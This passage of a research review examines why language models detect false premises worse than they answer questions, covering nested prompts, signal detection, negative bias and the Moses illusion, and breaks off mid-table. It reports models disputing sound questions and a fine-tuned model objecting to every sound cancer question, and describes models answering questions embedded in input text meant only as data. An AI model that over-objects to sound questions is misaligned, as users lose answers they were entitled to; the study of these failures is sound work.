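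Accuracy rose when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair, in every model that did better than chance. Under a simple version of the nesting hypothesis, this prompt should have been harder, because it quoted two sentences instead of one. Having a second sentence for comparison seems to have mattered more than the added quotation. Researchers could use the pairs in Syn-(QA)² to run the same test for premises, by showing a model the Google question and the Facebook question together and asking which one contains a false assumption.

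Hu and Levy gave the models no worked examples and acknowledge that examples might have narrowed the gap. The comparison between answering and detection used four examples in each task, so its results already include any benefit from them.

### Extra demands cost weaker models more

A child who knows the answer may still fail a test because the question is confusing. Developmental psychologists call such obstacles task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) investigated whether these demands hold back weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Base models are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

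Hu and Frank made two comparisons. The first was between asking and measuring, as in Hu and Levy's study, and covered grammar and the prediction of a passage's last word. The second was between production, where the model writes its own answer, and forced choice, where the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers. This comparison used number patterns and trick problems, such as one in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. Hu and Frank treat asking and production as the more demanding methods.

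For everything except word prediction, the gap between methods is given in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. The same gap in accuracy counts for more near the top of the scale, so the difference between 80% and 90% is 0.81, while the difference between 50% and 60% is 0.41.

| Contrast | Domain | Did the gap depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|
| Production and forced choice | Number patterns | Yes (*z* = 2.63, *p* = 0.009) |
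| Production and forced choice | Trick problems | Not significantly |
| Asking and measuring | Word prediction | Yes (*t* = 7.65, *p* = 0.005) |
| Asking and measuring | Grammar | Yes, but only just (*z* = 2.00, *p* = 0.046) |

The *p* in the last column is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference. In all four domains the gap tended to be smaller in larger models, but not in every family. In Pythia, the family with the least training data, it stayed about the same on number patterns and trick problems. On grammar it hardly changed in either Pythia or OLMo, whose models all scored close to 50% when asked. Oddly, larger models favored the tempting wrong answer more strongly on the trick problems.

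More training had a similar effect to more parameters. Hu and Frank tested OLMo-7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and in both domains the model performed well earlier with the easier method. Its performance on word prediction levelled off quickly at a high value when they measured it directly, but kept improving for much longer when they asked the model for the word.

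For false premises, however, Hu and Frank's two contrasts lead to opposite predictions. Detection should be harder than answering because it is metalinguistic, but easier because it is a choice between two fixed labels, while answering is production. We can't tell from their results which effect is larger. Nesting can explain why GPT-4 answered better than it detected only if judging a quoted question adds more difficulty than having only two possible replies removes.

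These results are hard to carry over for another reason. The probability of a sentence is a fairly direct measure of what a model has learned about grammar, because the model was built to predict words. A paragraph about who founded Google is a less direct measure of what the model knows, because the model has to recall facts and put them into words, and then somebody has to grade the result. Neither study compared quoted questions with quoted statements either, so the drop in performance they found comes from asking about language in general. The results do support one caution, which is that a poor detection score doesn't show that a model lacks the facts.

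### The deficit on newer models

In larger and newer models, asking the model about grammar works as well as measuring the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and often better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 pairs of sentences, using eight different prompts. Measuring gave better results in models below 70 billion parameters, while asking gave better results in those with 70 billion or more.

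White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, found the same change further down the scale. They generated three sets of 67,000 sentence pairs, using common, rare and very rare words. When they asked whether a sentence was acceptable, they counted a model as correct if the probability of "yes" was higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. Like their comparison of sentence probabilities, this compares the two sentences in a pair, so a general preference for "yes" or "no" does not affect accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sets.

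| Model | Measuring | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

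Only two small base models did worse when asked about a sentence's grammar than when measured by the sentence's probability. The instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, did best when asked. The gap between the two methods is large for the tuned Gemma, partly because tuning for conversation makes the probability of a bare sentence a poorer guide to its grammar. But the tuned Gemma also scored seven points higher than the base version when asked.

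Another result suggests that talk about language doesn't in itself confuse models. White and Arase also put each sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and measured the probability of the whole string. For the base models, this raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 79.7%. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) had already found that such a template consistently beat the usual measurement. So presenting a sentence as something to judge can help a model, as long as the model doesn't have to give its verdict in a separate word.

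A general weakness at metalinguistic judgement is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4's results. GPT-4 was a large, instruction-tuned model, and asking such models about grammar now works well. Llama-2-70B is a better candidate for this explanation, but it was the largest model in Hu and Frank's study, and their trend predicts the smallest gap for the largest models. The explanation could still hold if quoted questions are much harder to judge than quoted statements, or if premises are much harder to judge than grammar. Neither study of newer models tested either possibility.

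White and Arase found that going from common to very rare words lowered the base models' scores more when they asked for yes-or-no judgements (about 3.4 points on average) than in the measurements (about 1.5). If obscure facts behave like rare words, asking could be a particular handicap on a dataset like Syn-(QA)², but this is only an analogy.

Asking and measuring also often gave different answers for the same pair, even though both methods had high accuracy. Song and colleagues compared the two sets of answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely, and found a value of only about 0.25. A model can therefore have the knowledge to do well under both methods and still get different items right under each. The same could be true of answering questions and detecting false premises.

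### Models that answer a question they should leave alone

Hardly any of this bears on whether a model can hold back from answering the inner question. The best evidence on that comes from a test called DIM-Bench. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) told six models to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle a text that contained a task. If the text was a maths problem, a model asked to translate it should have produced the problem in another language. The prompt labelled the instruction "Instruction:" and the text "Input:", so the two were easy to tell apart.

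The models followed their instructions on 74% of the maths problems and 61% of the coding tasks, but only 5% of the time when the text was a story summary followed by a question about it. Hwang and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found that in most of them the model had tried to answer the question.

More capable models didn't do better at this. GPT-4o succeeded on 2% of the texts with a story question, and the older GPT-3.5 on 19%. On maths problems, by contrast, Llama-3.1 improved from 39% with 8 billion parameters to 81% with 70 billion. Telling the model to treat any question in the input as text didn't help much either, and the larger Llama still translated only 13% of the story questions with that warning.

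These numbers probably overstate the problem for detection. Longer texts made the distraction worse. GPT-4o translated 31% of the texts correctly when the input was about 360 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and 2% when it was about 3,000. A detection prompt is far shorter, and the quoted question sits next to the instruction. The benchmark also has no classification tasks. A model that has to reply "yes" or "no" has a much clearer reminder of its task than one that has to return a rewritten text.

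A model that can't hold back from answering the inner question should reply to a detection prompt with a date or a name instead of a label. This might explain why Flan-T5 mostly failed to give a valid label when it had no examples. It can't explain the results for Flan-T5 or Llama-2 with examples. Each favoured one label and scored about 50%, which on a balanced test is only possible if nearly every reply was a label. The models weren't answering the inner question in these tests, but they still couldn't judge it.

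A test could measure whether a model can leave a question unanswered separately from whether it can check a premise. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a score for how well a model separates instructions from data. An unrelated instruction is inserted either among the model's instructions or in the text it has to process, and the model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. Inserting unrelated questions instead would test whether the model can leave them unanswered, with no premise to check.

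### What the explanation predicts

If the quoted question is the main obstacle, removing it should eliminate most of the deficit, even though the model still has to check the same fact. The wordings below change the detection prompt one piece at a time. Each would need a matching version about Facebook, so that a preference for "yes" or "no" isn't mistaken for an improvement.

| Wording | What changed from the wording above | A large gain here would point to |
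|---|---|---|
| Does the question "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" contain a false assumption? | | |
| The question "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" assumes that he founded it. Does the question contain a false assumption? | The prompt supplies the premise | Trouble recovering the premise |
| Does the sentence "Mark Zuckerberg founded Google" contain a false claim? | A statement replaces the quoted question | Trouble with quoted questions |
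| Is it false that Mark Zuckerberg founded Google? | The quotation is gone | Trouble with quoted language of any kind |
| Did Mark Zuckerberg found Google? | "Yes" now means that the premise is true | Trouble with the reversed labels |

The hypothesis of Daswani and colleagues predicts that a model will improve most when a statement replaces the quoted question. A broader version, based on Hu and Levy, would also allow a large improvement when the quotation is removed. If a model does as badly on the plain question, its problem is the premise, not the nesting.

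If the deficit behaves like the gaps that Hu and Frank measured, it should also shrink as models grow. Larger models know more facts and should improve at both answering and detection, so the difference between the two is what should narrow. The few numbers available show no sign of this. On single-hop questions, GPT-4's gap was no smaller than Llama-2-70B's, and in log odds it was larger, at 1.7 against 1.3. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, requiring a yes or no first lowered the average score of Gemini 3 Flash about as much as that of the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

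Neither comparison is a fair test, though, because Llama-2 and Llama-3 both flagged almost everything. A fair test would need several sizes of the same model, all clearly better than chance at detecting false premises.

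## How hard the premise is to check when it stands alone

The simplest way to remove the nesting is to state the premise and ask whether it is true. Wang and colleagues did this with sentences such as "Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe", and told each model to reply with one word, "true" or "false". This removes the quoted question, the search for its premise and the reversed labels, so the model only has to check the fact. Most of the models still did badly, because they called most of the true premises false.

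### Judging ready-made premises

Wang and colleagues used four sets of questions in their study: CREPE, the search queries of (QA)², the single-hop pairs of Syn-(QA)², and Cancer-Myth. They used only Syn-(QA)² and Cancer-Myth for the premise test. Syn-(QA)² doesn't list its premises, so they rebuilt them by fitting the original Wikidata facts into sentence templates. A language model wrote the Cancer-Myth questions from common myths about cancer, and physicians then verified them. Cancer-Myth lists only its false premises, so one researcher wrote out by hand the premises of the questions without false premises.

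They tested Gemini 3 Flash, the same four small models as before, and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents. Each model judged the premises with no evidence, with the four most relevant passages, or with all the collected passages. The passages collected for Syn-(QA)² came from the Wikipedia pages of the two people or things in the premise. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 300 false and 300 true premises from Syn-(QA)².

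| Model | No evidence: false | No evidence: true | Four passages: false | Four passages: true | All passages: false | All passages: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3 | 74.0 | 95.0 | 67.7 | 95.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 26.0 | 96.7 | 32.0 | 97.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0 | 22.7 | 95.0 | 44.3 | 99.0 | 12.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 96.3 | 15.0 | 81.7 | 42.3 | 97.3 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98.0 | 9.0 | 95.0 | 43.0 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
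| MiniCheck | – | – | 96.7 | 40.3 | 97.0 | 46.0 |

When given no evidence, Llama-3 rejected 96% of the false premises, but it also rejected 77% of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy was only 59%. The other three small models scored between 53% and 59%, and Gemini scored 83%. Wang and colleagues write at one point that accuracy was mostly below 50% on the false-premise questions of Syn-(QA)², but their table shows that the low scores were on the questions with true premises.

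When given no evidence, even Gemini accepted only 33% of the true premises in Cancer-Myth, and a version of Llama-3 trained for medicine accepted 31%. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable. In one sound question, a man says that his pregnant wife has breast cancer and that her oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy. The annotator recorded the premise that ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. This is doubtful as a general statement, since ending a pregnancy has not been shown to improve survival, and a model that sees only the statement could reasonably call it false. The Syn-(QA)² figures are therefore a better guide.

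### Evidence and reasoning

All the small models did better on Syn-(QA)² with four passages, but they still rejected more than half of the true premises. Adding the remaining passages made Llama-3, OLMo and Qwen worse than they had been with no evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect the extra text was less relevant, and noticed that small models produced more gibberish when the input was long. On Cancer-Myth, only Llama-3 accepted substantially more true premises with four passages, while OLMo, Qwen and Gemma accepted fewer.

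Gemini did slightly worse with passages than without, perhaps because the passages left out many facts it could already recall. Web search brought its accuracy on true premises to 76.3%, which is only seven more premises out of 300 than it got right with no evidence. Wang and colleagues call this improvement substantial, but it is substantial only compared with the results from the retrieved passages. On Cancer-Myth, web search made no real difference.

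They also let Gemini reason before giving its verdict, and this never increased the share of true premises it accepted. With four passages from Syn-(QA)², the share fell from 68% to 53%, and with all the passages it fell from 66% to 51%. It hardly changed with no evidence or with web search. On Cancer-Myth, reasoning lowered the share by roughly 10 to 12 points in every condition. Gemini may have used the extra steps to look for confirmation in the passages and rejected the premise when it found none.

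### How much the nesting still matters

These results show that taking the premise out of the question isn't enough to make a model good at detecting false ones. Llama-3 only had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and it still did little better than chance. But the results don't show that nesting a premise inside a question is harmless, because Wang and colleagues were looking for the weak step in systems that correct false premises and didn't compare nested and plain wordings with everything else held constant.

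A rough comparison suggests that nesting could have some effect. The small models disputed practically every sound question when the nested yes/no step came first, and Gemini disputed about half. When the models judged the premises of those questions as plain statements, the small models accepted 9–26% and Gemini accepted 74%. But the plain test also supplied the premise, used more natural labels, and scored a single word instead of a full reply. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

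The study's Question to Statement method has the model turn the question into a statement, extract the premises from it and judge each one before replying. It allows a closer comparison with the nested yes-or-no step, because both begin with a question and end with a reply that the same judge scores. Without outside evidence, Question to Statement scored higher than the nested step on average across the two kinds of question, by about 16 points for Gemini, Qwen and Gemma and by 2 or 3 for OLMo, but it scored about 4 points lower for Llama-3. The improvement isn't necessarily due to the statement form, because the method also has the model write a passage of background knowledge to check the premises against.

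The results also help explain how a model can answer a question better than it judges the premise. When Gemini answered the sound questions from Syn-(QA)², it raised no objection to 91% of them, but when asked about the premises directly, it accepted only 74%. So it answered at least 17% of these questions without objecting to a premise that it would call false if asked. For Llama-3 the figure is at least 33%. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but a model can evidently answer a sound question without first accepting its premise.

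### Inferring that something is false from silence

Sources rarely record what didn't happen, so a model often has to infer that a premise is false from the lack of evidence for it, as Syn-(QA)²'s annotators did. A biography of Ranbir Kapoor may name his relatives, but it won't list all the film stars he isn't related to.

Some false premises are easier to detect because a known fact contradicts them. A person has only one biological mother, so knowing that Catharina Elisabeth Textor was Goethe's mother is enough to rule out Anne Frank. False claims about who founded Google can be ruled out in much the same way, because sources normally list all the founders. But people can have many relatives, awards and former schools, and finding one doesn't rule out another.

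How much silence proves depends on how likely the sources would be to mention the fact if it were true. Call that probability *s*, and let *p* be the probability that the premise is true before anyone looks it up. If the sources never assert a false premise, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the premise is true even though they don't mention it:

*P*(true | no mention) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

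The table shows this calculation for a famous fact, which sources would mention 95% of the time, and an obscure one, which they would mention 30% of the time. Both percentages are illustrative. The columns assume that 50% of premises are true, as in a balanced test, or 87%, which follows from the WildChat estimate if each question has one premise that could be false.

| | Half of the premises are true | 87% of the premises are true |
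|---|---|---|
| Famous fact (*s* = 0.95) | 5% | 25% |
| Obscure fact (*s* = 0.30) | 41% | 82% |

A model can reasonably reject every premise it can't confirm when the facts are famous. When they are obscure, rejection is right slightly more than half the time in a test with equal numbers of true and false premises, but only about one time in five in ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues think the models follow something like this policy, rejecting premises they can't verify. A model that always did so would reject every false premise and accept only the true ones it could confirm, which is close to the pattern in their results. MiniCheck's scores also fit this explanation. It is meant to check a claim against the text it is given, and it accepted only 46% of the true premises even with all the passages, so the passages probably didn't state many of the facts clearly.

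But a model that simply preferred the word "false" would produce a similar pattern. Web search also gave Gemini access to far more text but barely increased the number of true premises it accepted, which suggests that missing evidence isn't the whole explanation. One could test this by giving the models true premises that everyone knows, such as "Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook". If they rejected many of those, missing evidence would not be the reason.

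### When a similar name passes as a match

A false premise may also be hard to detect because it closely resembles a true one. Most people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", including many who know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The Moses question is built much like those in Syn-(QA)², with one name replaced by a similar one.

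Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that Erickson and Mattson warned participants some questions might be unanswerable, but participants who knew the relevant facts still answered 52% of the false-premise questions as if nothing were wrong. When other participants judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false, they missed 26.5% of the errors. People, too, seem to do better with a plain statement, although the statement also moved the name to the front, where it is easier to notice. The similarity between the wrong name and the right one also matters a great deal, since the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

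Reder and Kusbit (1991) compared spotting the error with answering despite it. In their "gist" condition, participants were told to ignore small errors, so "two" was the right reply to the Moses question. In the "literal" condition, they were told to say "can't say" if a question contained an error and to answer it otherwise. Büttner (2002) tabulates the results in *Moses and the Ark*. In the first experiment, 75.6% of replies were correct in the gist condition, against 61.7% or 42.1% in the literal one, depending on how many facts were associated with the information requested. In the fourth experiment, the figures were 76% and 57%. Participants were also faster in the gist condition.

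Reder and Kusbit took this as evidence against the idea that people notice the error and politely overlook it, because doing so would make the gist task the harder one. They also tested whether people simply forgot the facts or failed to read the name. Studying the facts beforehand helped participants answer faster and more accurately, but it did not help them detect the errors. Participants also spent at least as long reading the wrong name when they missed the error as when they caught it. The remaining explanation was partial matching, in which people accept a question if it fits what they remember closely enough. Moses and Noah are both old men from the Bible with a story about water, while Nixon has little in common with either.

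Reder and Kusbit's "answering" task was nearly the opposite of the one given to language models in 2024, though the results look similar. In the gist condition, people were supposed to answer "two" to the Moses question, whereas a model that did this would fail. Reder and Kusbit therefore showed that overlooking an error is easier than reporting it, but not that correcting an error is easier than reporting it.

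*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) used a task closer to the detection task that researchers give to models. One group of 26 students only pressed a button to say whether each question was distorted or normal. Another 26 followed the literal instructions. The researchers counted a question only if a later test showed that the student knew the fact.

| Reply | Detection only | Detection and answering |
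|---|---|---|
| Flagged a false-premise question | 62% | 40% |
| Treated a false-premise question as normal | 38% | 37% |
| Said "don't know" to a false-premise question | not an option | 19% |
| Wrongly flagged a sound question | 11% | 5% |

Students who only had to detect errors flagged more of them, but they missed just as many. Much of the difference comes from the "don't know" replies, which the button task didn't allow. Kamas and colleagues also calculated how well each group told distorted questions from undistorted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores, 0.83 and 0.79, were not significantly different. Not having to answer made people more willing to call a question distorted, but not clearly better at recognising when it was.

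Kamas and colleagues drew attention to the name by printing it in capitals, but this helped only a little. The share of errors the students missed fell from 34% to 25%, but they also flagged more valid questions. It worked better to first ask a question about something that distinguishes the two names, such as "What sea did Moses part?" The students then missed 30% of errors instead of about 42%, and they were not significantly more likely to flag questions in general. This may be relevant to free-text answers, since a model that writes several sentences about a person has more chances to mention something that doesn't fit.

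Which task is easier can depend on how similar the wrong name is to the right one. In a Dutch experiment from 1997 that Büttner tabulates, participants either answered questions while ignoring wrong names or detected the wrong names. With similar names, 53% of replies were correct when answering and 39% when detecting. With dissimilar names, the figures were 49% and 59%. If models behaved the same way, a dataset built with deliberately similar substitutes, such as Syn-(QA)², would make detection look unusually hard.

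In the plain true-or-false test, models made the opposite error from people, who accept false premises and rarely object to sound questions. Llama-3 accepted only 4% of the false premises but rejected 77% of the true ones. Similar names can't have been its main problem, because it accepted so few false premises. They could matter more in models that tend to accept premises, or when a model answers the question directly. Gemini ignored or reinforced the false premise in 24% of its direct answers on Syn-(QA)², but accepted only 8% of the same premises when it judged them alone. Wang and colleagues didn't vary how similar the names were, so their results can't show whether partial matching was the cause.

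### What it costs to check premises first

Many systems for handling false premises check the question before answering it. Wang and colleagues compared several of them with direct answering. The most basic first asks the yes-or-no question nested in the original. Others, such as Question to Statement, extract the premises and judge each one. PreWoMe has the model write feedback on the premises and a plan for its answer, while Self-Dual-Critique only adds an instruction to look for errors before replying. Wang and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score, once with false-premise questions alone and once with both false-premise and true-premise questions.

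On a test of false-premise questions, nearly all of these look like improvements. To estimate their effect in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues weighted the average scores on their five-point scale by the share of false-premise questions they had found in WildChat:

*V* = 0.13 × *V*<sub>F</sub> + 0.87 × *V*<sub>T</sub>

*V*<sub>F</sub> is the average score on false-premise questions and *V*<sub>T</sub> is the average on sound ones. The next table applies this to Gemini's replies on Cancer-Myth without evidence, using the published score distributions. The last column gives the share of false-premise questions above which each method would beat direct answering.

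| Method | False-premise questions | Sound questions | Weighted score | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 12% |
| Direct answer | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | – |
| Self-Dual-Critique | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 53% |
| Extract premises, then check | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 50% |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 37% |
| Question to Statement | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 | 41% |
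| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 | 47% |
| Nested yes/no first | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 60% |

Asking the nested question first more than doubled the score on false-premise questions, but it made replies much worse on questions with sound premises, which are far more common. PreWoMe would score highest if half of the questions had a false premise, as in many test sets, but it scores well below direct answering when only 13% do. Llama-3 shows the same trade-off on Syn-(QA)², where its weighted score falls from about 3.5 for direct answers to 1.5 with the nested step.

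Wang and colleagues conclude that direct answering is the best method under this weighting. That is broadly right, but for Gemini on Cancer-Myth, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question did as well as direct answering, and the two methods remain level when their scores are averaged over all the evidence conditions. Gemma on Syn-(QA)² is a clearer exception, scoring about 3.7 with PreWoMe and 3.1 with direct answers when it had no evidence.

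Fine-tuning could go wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so they took sound questions from ARC-DA, a general science dataset. Without evidence, the trained model corrected 89% of the false premises about cancer but also disputed every sound cancer question. It had probably learned to assume that any question about cancer has a false premise.

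The weighting treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which may be wrong for medical questions. An unnecessary objection wastes a patient's time and may cause worry, but a reply that accepts a false belief about treatment could lead to a dangerous decision. If missing a false premise counted four times as much as disputing a true one, PreWoMe would match direct answering when 13% of questions had false premises, instead of the 37% in the table.

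## Preference for one answer word

A model can be fairly good at distinguishing true premises from false ones and still score badly at detection because it favours one of the two answers. Llama-3, for example, labelled 96% of the false premises false when it classified them on their own, but also 77% of the true ones. It could partly tell them apart, but its balanced accuracy of 59% doesn't show how well. Signal detection theory separates this ability from the preference for one answer.

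### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose each premise gives the model some amount of evidence that it is false. False premises give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so some true premises look more doubtful than some false ones. The model replies "false" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

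*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. When *c* is 0, the model is equally accurate on both kinds of premise. A negative *c* means the model answers "false" too readily, and a positive *c* means it doesn't do so readily enough.

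For Llama-3, *z*(0.96) is 1.75 and *z*(0.773) is 0.75, so *d′* is 1.00 and *c* is −1.25. If Llama-3 had the same sensitivity but a threshold at the midpoint, its accuracy would be Φ(*d′*/2), or 69%, where Φ is the inverse of *z*. Leaning towards "false" therefore lowers its accuracy by about ten points. The table shows the same calculation for the five models that Wang and colleagues tested on Syn-(QA)² premises without evidence.

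| Model | *d′* | *c* | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy if *c* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.07 | −0.39 | 83% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | −1.25 | 59% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | −1.03 | 59% | 65% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.75 | −1.41 | 56% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 | −1.70 | 54% | 64% |

The bias raises Gemini's error rate by about two percentage points and the small models' error rates by six to ten. But low sensitivity is the bigger problem for the small models. Llama-3 got 41% of its verdicts wrong, and without the bias it would still get 31% wrong.

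The calculation also changes how to interpret an earlier result. Llama-3's accuracy fell from 59% to 56% when it had all the collected passages. The passages made it more likely to say "false", with *c* going from −1.25 to −1.73. But there is no sign that they made it worse at telling false premises from true ones, since *d′* went from 1.0 to 1.2, a difference that could be chance. With only the four most relevant passages, *d′* rose to 1.5 and *c* to −0.9, so both improved.

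These formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for false premises as for true ones. That may well be wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the equal-spread assumption on three models that had to tell correct answers to factual questions from incorrect ones. If you plot *z*(hit rate) against *z*(false-alarm rate) at many thresholds, equal spreads give a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84.

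A slope of 0.6 would mean one group's evidence is about 1.7 times as spread out as the other's. If the evidence were more spread out for false premises, Llama-3 would score 79% with a threshold that made it equally accurate on true and false premises. If it were more spread out for true premises, Llama-3 would score 57%, slightly less than it does now. The 69% figure is therefore rough. Gemini's figure varies much less, between 83% and 87% under the same two assumptions, because its threshold is already close to the middle.

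### Could bias explain GPT-4's gap?

The same theory can be used to check the 2024 result, in which GPT-4 scored 89% on answering single-hop questions but 60% on detecting false premises in them. Daswani and colleagues published only the overall detection accuracy, and many combinations of sensitivity and bias would produce 60%. With no bias, *d′* would be 0.5. If GPT-4 flagged 22% of the false-premise questions and 2% of the sound ones, its accuracy would also be 60%, but *d′* would be 1.3.

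A model needs a *d′* of about 2.5 to score 89% without bias. If GPT-4 had been that sensitive, only an extreme bias toward one answer could have lowered its score to 60%. It would have flagged either about 20% of the false-premise questions and almost none of the sound ones, or nearly all of the false-premise questions and about 80% of the sound ones. Daswani and colleagues reported strong biases in Flan-T5, PaLM-2 and Llama-2, so they would probably have mentioned one this large in GPT-4. A smaller bias could still account for part of the gap.

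### Saying "no" when the answer is unknown

In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) reported an early sign that models lean towards negative verdicts. They took yes-or-no questions that came with a passage of text and turned each into two statements, one giving "yes" as the answer and the other "no", so one of the two had to be true. But ChatGPT called both statements false when the question was whether quartz could still be useful to people in a world without plants or oxygen.

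Across all 2,290 questions, ChatGPT rejected 47% of the true statements and accepted 22% of the false ones. GPT-4 made fewer errors, but it also did worse on the true statements, rejecting 26% of them and accepting 18% of the false ones. Each pair required the same knowledge, so a lack of knowledge alone would not explain why errors were more common on the true statements. The models may have favoured the word "False" or been too ready to reject any statement. The experiment can't separate these explanations because "False" always meant rejection.

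The same researchers tried to separate them a year later. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models each question in two formats. In one, the model had to say "yes" or "no". In the other, it chose between two options that spelled out the content, for example a statement and its negation, so it could reject a claim without writing "no". For each format they calculated how much better the model did when the negative answer was right:

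Δ = accuracy when "no" is correct − accuracy when "yes" is correct

Their negative bias score is half the difference between the formats:

Negative bias score = ½(Δ<sub>yes/no</sub> − Δ<sub>two options</sub>)

The score is positive if a model favours the negative answer more when it has to write "no". The researchers used a separate test to sort each model's questions by whether it answered correctly, answered incorrectly, or replied that it didn't know. The score was highest for the "don't know" questions, where it was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o averaged 0.05 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on "don't know" questions, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.11 and 0.28. Mistral-7B was an exception, with scores slightly below zero throughout.

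Models seem to fall back on "no" when they lack the answer, and more so when they have to write the word. When only the form of the reply changed, to a choice between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", three of the four models usually leaned less towards the negative answer and did better overall.

Because the score is a difference, it can be high even when the yes/no answers are balanced. On the HotpotQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer, Δ was 0.01 in the yes/no format, but the score was 0.23 because the model was strongly biased towards the affirmative option in the other format. It is safer to look at the two formats separately.

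Adding the relevant text reduced the preference. For questions that GPT-4o didn't know, Δ in the yes/no format fell from 0.27 to 0.15, and for Qwen it fell from 0.83 to 0.41. Allowing the reply "Unanswerable" removed the preference almost entirely for both models, but Qwen then gave that reply to 60% of the questions that it knew and had correctly answered with "no".

Song, Yu and Yoon also conclude that chain-of-thought prompting usually strengthens negative bias. The figures for questions the models didn't know only partly support this. Qwen's Δ in the yes/no format hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.79, and its score rose mainly because its preference for the negative option disappeared in the two-option format. GPT-4o leaned further towards "no", with Δ rising from 0.27 to 0.42, but it also moved towards the negative option when it didn't have to write the word, from −0.16 to −0.05.

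One of their examples suggests why. Asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes". When it reasoned first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, reported no widely available information that he had studied there, and changed its answer to "no". The error came from treating a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim, not from a preference for a particular answer word.

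### Agreement and disagreement

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on nine classification tasks using legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other prompts asked a yes-or-no question about the first label, such as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

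In English, every model chose the negative verdict more often when the neutral choice became a yes-or-no question, with increases of 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern. For example, GPT-4o gave fewer negative verdicts in German and more in Polish. Braun concludes that models have a bias in English towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

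The published counts don't support the claim that models prefer one answer word. Answering "no" to "Is this clause valid?" rejects the label, but answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" accepts it. A model with a consistent opinion would therefore say "no" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, or 50% of the time overall. The table shows how often each model said "no" in English.

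| Model | "Is it …?" | "Do you disagree that it is …?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
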